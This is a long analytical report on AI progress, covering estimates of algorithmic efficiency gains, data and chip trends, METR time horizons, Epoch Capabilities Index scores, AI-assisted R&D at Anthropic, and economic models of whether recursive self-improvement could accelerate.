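Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the gain from better methods using METR's time horizons instead of loss. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Within two families of models that differed mainly in compute, ten times the compute made the horizon only about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, effective compute must have grown almost 14-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves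 about 3.5-fold a year for better methods, with a 95% range of 2 to 37.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now thinks the total is higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This estimate covers the whole training process, including reinforcement learning. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher figure for how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model falls.

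A simpler approach is to track one fixed target. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, an average of 2.5-fold a year.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
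| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute for a given time horizon | 2019–2025 | about 3.5 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time for GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | about 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI | Compute for a given ability, all training stages | best guess in 2026 | about 10 times |
| MIRI | Compute to match an earlier model's ability | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The lower figures mostly describe pretraining, while the higher ones include later stages of training and rely on test scores, which may overstate gains in ability. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can copy known methods or train on a stronger model's answers. For example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of BERT, the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

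Small samples also cause some of the spread in estimates. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that one pair to a full year would give a 244-million-fold (5^12) gain in efficiency.

### Gains that grow with scale

Even the lower estimates are hard to trace to particular inventions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by ablation. They mainly compare the *LSTM*, a leading network design for language before 2017, with the *transformer*, which replaced it. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly.

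The team first replaced the modern parts of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern parts each saved less than a factor of two. All the tested changes since the LSTM together saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. The team then included published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. This brought the total saving to a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unaccounted for.

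Scale may explain most of that gap. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the transformers' advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 of the loss floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. In contrast, the improvements to transformers since 2017 reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested.

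Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for training runs in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla team's better division of compute between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more in larger runs, cuts it by a factor of 3.7, and the other changes cut it by 2.6. Together, these changes cut compute by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. In a run of only 10^16 operations, the total factor could be as low as 20. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work for yearly gains of 2.5 times in the largest runs and 1.5 times in small ones. By either set of figures, developers with little compute gained much less from the same inventions.

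The measured rate also depends on which older model researchers choose for comparison. In a hypothetical series of ever larger transformers, all use mixture of experts and none adds a new invention. Each has a bigger advantage over an LSTM than the one before, so efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year. But each has the same twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so by that measure efficiency doesn't grow at all. A long record of exponential gains may therefore come partly from using old inventions in larger runs.

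The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations and the team had to extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Few researchers have worked out how best to train large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Anson Ho adds that ability kept improving in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

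### If better methods need more compute

Scale dependence matters for self-improvement because AI systems might improve their own methods much faster than anyone can build chips. Researchers often assume that ability equals *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Better methods then always help. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

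ability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing. If *T* then doubles to 200, some of the unused improvement in *A* takes effect, and ability quadruples to 40,000. AI systems that could improve only their methods would therefore stop improving once ability reached *T*². The equation with the feedback exponent *r* leaves out this kind of hard limit.

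The same paper replies that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because compute was growing and they were looking for such methods. If compute had stayed scarce, they would have had more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, gives the reply some support. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold gain, or about 6.5-fold a year, so people can find large gains at small scale when they aim for them. But contestants can also save time by running the chips more efficiently, without reducing the number of operations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which uses the contest to study algorithmic progress, warns that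 some of the gains may exploit the benchmark itself.

There is also evidence against the reply. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. If so, a shortage of chips would limit the discovery of better methods as well as their use. Whitfill and colleagues similarly assume in their forecast that progress in methods depends on compute for experiments. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, the date when AI can complete month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. The model rules out self-sustaining acceleration by assumption, so its results are not evidence against such acceleration.

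### Better data

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because most of the residual comes from better data. A repost of the essay, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, adds a forecast that developers will run out of data between 2028 and 2031, and that progress will then slow. According to Epoch AI's summary of the evidence, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars.

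Patel and Han tested the idea in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, the newer text cut the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, while the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both together cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

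This supports Millidge for small pretraining runs, but data may matter less at the frontier. Poor text harms small models more because they have little capacity, while a large model can absorb a lot of it. Compute savings also understate the benefit of better recipes, because much research on model design went into making huge runs possible at all, for example by keeping training stable. The newer text collections were mostly better selections from the same web pages, so such gains must eventually run out unless developers find new text or can produce useful synthetic text, which the experiment did not test.

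Better data and longer training also help small models beat older, larger ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, scores well above GPT-3 on MMLU with about a ninth of the parameters, though training it took about as much compute. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues from this pattern that small models are overtaking large ones, but old large models are easier to beat than new ones.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared thousands of models that anyone can download. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, and found that it rose with compute. On four of six tests, the curve relating score to compute in one period also fitted models from the next three months, while in mathematics the newer models did better than the curve predicted. This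 is only weak evidence that methods had stopped improving on the four tests. Even if efficiency triples every year, it rises by only about a third in three months, which may hardly change a score.

### Chips

Under Moore's law, transistor counts doubled about every two years, or 32-fold in a decade, but the pace has slowed. In 2023 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said that a doubling now took closer to three years, which would mean about tenfold in a decade. The amount of computing a dollar buys matters more to AI developers. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that AI chips' performance per dollar was rising by around 30% a year.

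Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, spending must grow about 2.5-fold a year to account for the rest.

Cheaper chips also complicate comparisons of cost. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calculated that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in early 2026. That is a factor of about 600, or 2.5 a year. If the price of computing halved every two years, cheaper chips would account for a factor of about 11. Better methods and data would account for the remaining factor of about 53, or only 1.8 a year.

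### Whether the yearly gains are shrinking

The clearest slowdown is in chips. If the number of transistors doubles every three years instead of every two, the yearly gain falls from about 41% to 26%. Developers have so far made up for this by buying more chips, which has kept compute growing but raised its cost.

No series shows a clear slowdown in algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues compared the pace before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. In every case their central estimate of the pace was higher afterwards, though usually only slightly, and the test was too weak to detect small changes. They also found that algorithms' share of total progress fell over time, which they attribute mainly to the faster growth of compute.

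The higher recent estimates do not show that progress has sped up, because they count more kinds of improvement and use different methods. The 700-fold gain on GPT-2's loss compares only two dates, so the pace could have risen or fallen in between without changing the average.

Sceptics can find better support in the work of Gundlach and colleagues. By their account, most of the gain up to 2023 came from the introduction of the transformer in 2017 and a better division of compute in 2022, and the gain kept growing because training runs kept getting larger. The yearly gains may not have shrunk yet, but they would if compute stopped growing and nobody found another invention as important as the transformer. If Millidge is right that most of the gain came from better data, efficiency could keep rising for a while even with fixed compute, until developers ran out of ways to improve the data.

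## The record of successive models: is the pace slowing?

GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and OpenAI released it 29 months later. The next six numbered versions, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, added another 11 points in 11 months, so the yearly gain rose from about 10 points to 12. The average gain per version fell to less than 2 points, which seems to confirm the sceptics' first claim, but frequent releases make each step smaller even when progress is not slowing. Gains per year are therefore a better guide than gains per generation.

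### The index since 2023

Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record when they came out. The line for models that answer without a long chain of reasoning rises about 6 points a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The line for reasoning models, which starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, rises 14 points a year.

| Model | Release | ECI score |
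|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The second line shows no sign of bending downwards. The best score rose by about 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and at about the same rate between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, the record according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. The 14-point trend predicts about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model, so the new score is at the top of the range. One result is only weak evidence that progress has sped up, but it is hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

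The acceleration in 2024 is better established than its size or date. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% range of 121 to 130. Even if the correct score is 121, models without long reasoning gained less than 9 points a year up to GPT-4.5, well below the later rate. In an earlier analysis that included models going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. It dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

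### Tasks that take people hours

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is based on how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every 218 days. They used two existing collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and 66 new, shorter tasks. In the first version of the paper, titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

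METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model tries every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The people start with no more background than the model has, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could finish in two hours. Somebody who knew the project might be much quicker.

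A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on each task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The recent doubling time is much shorter than 218 days, but the estimate depends on the choice of tasks. With the original tasks, horizons doubled every 109 days among models released since 2024, or about tenfold a year. When METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January, the figure for the same models fell to 89 days, or about 17-fold a year.

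The tasks are no longer long enough to measure the best models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and in a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. Understanding AI reports that the likely range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at the recent pace. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Measured time horizons therefore grew rapidly up to early 2026, but they are now too imprecise to show whether the pace has changed since.

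In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the excitement over Mythos by arguing that a 50% success rate is a low bar. METR's tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement, he noted, if a model had to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as the length of job one can hand to a machine. It matters less for the pace of progress, because METR finds that horizons at 50% and 80% have grown very similarly. Nobody has reliable figures for 99%, which would require many more tasks.

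The record also can't rule out a ceiling. METR found that exponential growth fits the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. An S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and later flattens, would fit about as well, but small changes in the data would change its predicted ceiling enormously.

### Progress inside Anthropic

Released models give a delayed picture of progress because developers use their newest models internally first. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main result, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), which meant Anthropic had made about as much progress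 in one year as in the previous two.

The doubling is less certain than that range suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR also warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, or that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been greater than the figures showed.

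Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations. Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote about OpenAI's perplexity figures, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. But the internal models keep moving further from the old trend, which a single jump cannot easily explain.

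### The same gain from ever larger inputs

Steady yearly progress is compatible with sharply diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues use ECI points as a unit of ability in their study of self-improvement, and the same unit makes it possible to set gains beside inputs. Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which is within the range of estimates. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold. Suppose also that the index rises by 6.5 points whenever effective compute is multiplied by *e*, or about 2.718. The expected gain per year is

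6.5 × ln(4.5 × 3) = 6.5 × 2.60 ≈ 17 points

This is close to the observed gain of 14 points, though the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. The expected gain is 14 points if efficiency only doubles each year and 25 if it rises tenfold.

The table follows the 17-point case for three years, starting with one unit of effective compute.

| Year | Effective compute at the end | Units added | Points gained | Points per added unit |
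|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 17 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 182 | 169 | 17 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2,460 | 2,278 | 17 | 0.0075 |

Progress per year is constant, but each added unit of input produces 13.5 times less progress than it did the year before. If developers instead added the same 12.5 units every year, the gains would be 17 points, then 4.3, then 2.6, then 1.8. Successive models have not shown such shrinking gains because their developers have multiplied the inputs every year.

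Better methods cost relatively little to use once somebody has found them, but larger training runs are expensive. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the cost of those runs rises about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spent $100 million on a training run would have to spend about $4 billion on one three years later to keep up with the growth in compute.

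The best models can also be expensive to run, since they often work on hard problems for a long time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt to compare what models and people achieve for the same money. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contestants spend about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% speed-up, though it considers this figure very uncertain. Six AI models then worked on an already highly optimized entry, with up to $10,000 per attempt for computing and running costs.

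GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1% and 1.5% faster. The *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement, was at most $3,300. The model is better value than the person only below that budget. Further spending on the newer models still brought smaller returns than further spending on people.

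### The "wall" of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Marcus, who had published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022, thought this confirmed what he had long argued. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many users found it disappointing for its price. GPT-5 had a similar reception that August.

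The index supports part of this account. GPT-4.5 scored 138, more than any earlier model that did not use long reasoning, but only 11 points more than GPT-4, which was released almost two years before it. It scored 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Bigger pretraining runs were producing slower progress than the new reasoning methods.

But GPT-5's score of 150 was within a tenth of a point of the 14-point trend. The model probably seemed a small step because OpenAI had released o3-pro, which scored 147.5, only two months before. People who had last used GPT-4 would have seen a 24-point improvement.

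The best score rose by another 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, so those who concluded in 2024 that AI progress as a whole was stalling were wrong. The narrower claim that pretraining was yielding less was much easier to defend, and Marcus says his 2022 essay was about the limits of pure scaling. But the slowdown in pretraining may have been temporary, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026.

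A related claim appeared in November 2026 in the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which is published every five years. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired its panel of 12 experts. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thinks scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now reaching its limits. The panel's reasons are that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that the compute for the most advanced models costs too much.

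These limits would not necessarily slow AI progress. The AI100 panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, and the index's faster rise since 2024 has already coincided with longer reasoning. Experts also disagree about how near the limits are. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that developers could probably overcome bottlenecks in compute, electricity and data until 2030. The panel may still be right that companies will become less willing to pay. It found that AI's benefits do not yet appear in national economic statistics or companies' returns, and it expected its report to be out of date by the time anyone read it.

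### If computing power grows more slowly

If compute grew more slowly, we would see how much of the progress depends on it. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and assuming that horizons double every 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculated that AI would succeed at month-long tasks half the time after about eight more doublings, which would take 4.8 years from o1's release and end in late 2029. They expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, but thought that more investment in algorithms would partly compensate.

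Whitfill and colleagues expect a larger effect, because their version of Jones's equation replaces the number of researchers with the compute that developers spend on experiments. If that compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the same rate. As before, λ measures how much extra research input speeds up progress and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their main result is

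growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

All growth rates here are logarithmic, so a drop from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate. γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β represents the effect of the better methods developers find by running more experiments.

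The same reasoning applies to the index. With 4.5-fold yearly growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, λ/β is about 0.73. If the growth rate of compute halved on a log scale, to 2.1-fold a year, efficiency would grow only 1.7-fold a year, and the yearly gain on the index would fall from 17 points to 8.5. If efficiency kept growing threefold a year regardless, the gain would still be 12 points. Much of the disagreement about a future slowdown in compute is over which case is closer to the truth.

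To check one part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues used their two model families whose members differ mainly in compute, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% when the researchers replaced each model's compute with the least compute that, according to the Chinchilla formula, could have reached the same loss. The line flattened a little among the largest models, which might mean γ falls as compute grows. The researchers do not regard the test as decisive.

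The forecast uses OpenAI projections in which compute grows at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. Month-long tasks are delayed by seven years at 80% reliability and by four years at 50%.

Progress at Anthropic accelerated, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This fits poorly with a model in which progress is proportional to compute. The model could still be right if compute for experiments had grown faster, but it leaves out the other obvious explanation, that AI was doing more of the research. Kwa and colleagues had expected this to become important once horizons reached tens of hours.

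### Why the trend cannot reveal its own cause

Models can improve at the same steady rate on the index for different reasons. Suppose that in one world compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, while in another compute grows 13.5-fold and efficiency never changes. The index rises by 17 points a year in both, so nobody could tell the two worlds apart from their models' scores. If compute stopped growing, progress in the first world could continue at about 7 points a year, provided that methods kept improving at the same rate, while progress in the second would stop at once.

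Several causes usually change together. When the index sped up in 2024, developers were both introducing long reasoning and spending more on reinforcement learning. Mythos's high scores also have several possible explanations. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that they might have been a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind its rivals and caught up. Anthropic might also have increased training compute unusually sharply. In that case, the model would have arrived early at a level that was coming anyway, and the next few gains might be smaller. Marcus attributes much of the improvement to tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code.

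Choosing between these explanations requires information about the inputs, and companies keep most of it secret. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic because the company showed METR's researchers the figures. METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is more tentative, and METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

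Even a correct explanation of the scores would apply only to the kind of work the tests cover. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the trends greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can complete.

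## Research effort: are improvements getting harder to find?

Economists compare progress with the research effort behind it to find out whether steady progress comes from easy improvements or from more and more people looking for them. They began with older technologies, which have decades of records.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known comparison is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. It counts researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of university graduates, so money spent on equipment counts as the researchers it could have paid for.

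From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year with continuous compounding. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over that period, so each one contributed about an eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971. The 2017 working paper version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, gives increases from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of the chip industry's research spending is counted.

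"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity in nearly every field it examines. In cancer research, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Each clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

The table also gives the *return to research*, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. This equals λ/β in Jones's equation for the growth of technology, and Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results.

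| Field | Change in research productivity per year | β | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | about 5 |
| Whole US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | about 0.3 |
| Wheat yields | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips improved by far the most for each doubling of research effort, with the transistor count doubling roughly five times. Bloom and colleagues explain that productivity fell so fast because the industry increased its research effort so much.

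A self-improvement loop, in which a technology does its own research, speeds up when the return is above 1, meaning that λ is greater than β. Chip research did get harder, as Thorstad says, but with a return of 5, it did not get hard enough to stop such a loop from accelerating.

### Ideas or growth

The finding that research productivity is falling depends on measuring output as percentage growth, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls an odd baseline. By its count, chips have gone through 25 doublings since the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as many transistors as the first one did. Unsurprisingly, this takes 25 times as many researchers. Measured by transistors added, a researcher's yearly output rose more than 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting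 harder to achieve?"

For self-improving AI, however, percentage growth is the right measure. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, whether efficiency has gone from 1 to 2 or from 32 million to 64 million. Self-improvement speeds up if the larger workforce produces the next doubling in less time.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that firms now get more patents from a given amount of research, but that their growth has declined after controlling for growth in patents. By this measure, ideas are not getting harder to find, but they contribute less to growth. A patent can cover a large advance or a trivial one, though, so a rise in patents does not show that research is as productive as it was. Counting improvements in AI has the same problem, because a laboratory that finds twice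 as many improvements, each half as large, is making no faster progress.

### Returns in software

Better algorithms need no new factories, so software is a closer comparison for AI than wheat or chips. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated the return to research in five areas of software. The table combines their 90% ranges with the central estimates that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives for the same work.

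| Area | Return to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training data needed) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but SAT solvers are the only case where the whole range is above 1. Chess has the best data and the lowest return. Even for chess, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found only weak evidence that research effort caused the progress, because success may also attract researchers to a field.

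In the Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show what such numbers imply for AI that does all its own research. In their example, one AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but the returns to research are about 0.6 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

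Their best guess for current AI software is a return of between 1 and 4. This is higher than most measured values because they allow up to a factor of two for techniques that multiply the effect of better training, and up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had increasing computing power for experiments. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range allows for both a slowdown and an explosion.

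Forethought adds that progress could be very fast at first even if it is slowing down. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month, AI software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

### Researchers without more chips

A fixed stock of chips would hold back AI research less if more thinking could make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose a laboratory has one unit each of labour and compute, which matter equally and together produce one unit of research. With an elasticity of 2, a hundred times the labour and the same compute would produce about 30 units. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would produce 1.98, and no amount of labour could produce more than 2. With any elasticity below 1, AI researchers could sustain an acceleration on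 fixed chips only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily compute and employees can replace each other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. In the baseline model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 2.6% more compute per employee, which means the two are readily substitutable.

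The second model counts the experiments a company can run on models near the size of its largest. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

The data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training. The second model is supposed to measure how companies adjusted the number of possible experiments, but this assumption holds that number constant. The baseline result is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. With a different calculation, the elasticity fell from 2.6 to 0.89, just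 below the critical value of 1.

People could also be a bottleneck. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the research that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, efficiency alone helps less and less as people's unfinished tasks pile up. The model does not include limits on compute.

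### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces into a test of whether AI progress is accelerating through its own contribution. They multiply three numbers:

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the return to research, *b* is how much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises research productivity, and *c* is how many points the index gains when efficiency is multiplied by *e*. The estimates are 1 for *a* and 6.5 for *c*. With these values, progress sustains its own acceleration if *b* is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

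To see why, suppose a new model scores one point higher and makes research 15% more productive. With a return of 1, algorithmic efficiency ends up about 15% higher than it would have been. That adds 0.15 × 6.5, or about one more point, which raises productivity by another 15%, and so on.

Their estimate of the actual value of *b* starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is

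ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point

One extra point then leads to about 0.56 of a point more, which leads to 0.32, then 0.18, and so on. These additional gains shrink toward zero and add up to about 1.3 points. Such a loop more than doubles the effect of any outside improvement but cannot keep accelerating without more outside inputs.

The table shows how the result changes with the size of the productivity gain over those 16 points.

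| Gain in research productivity | Per ECI point | Further points from each point gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| 11.7 times | 15.4% | 1 |

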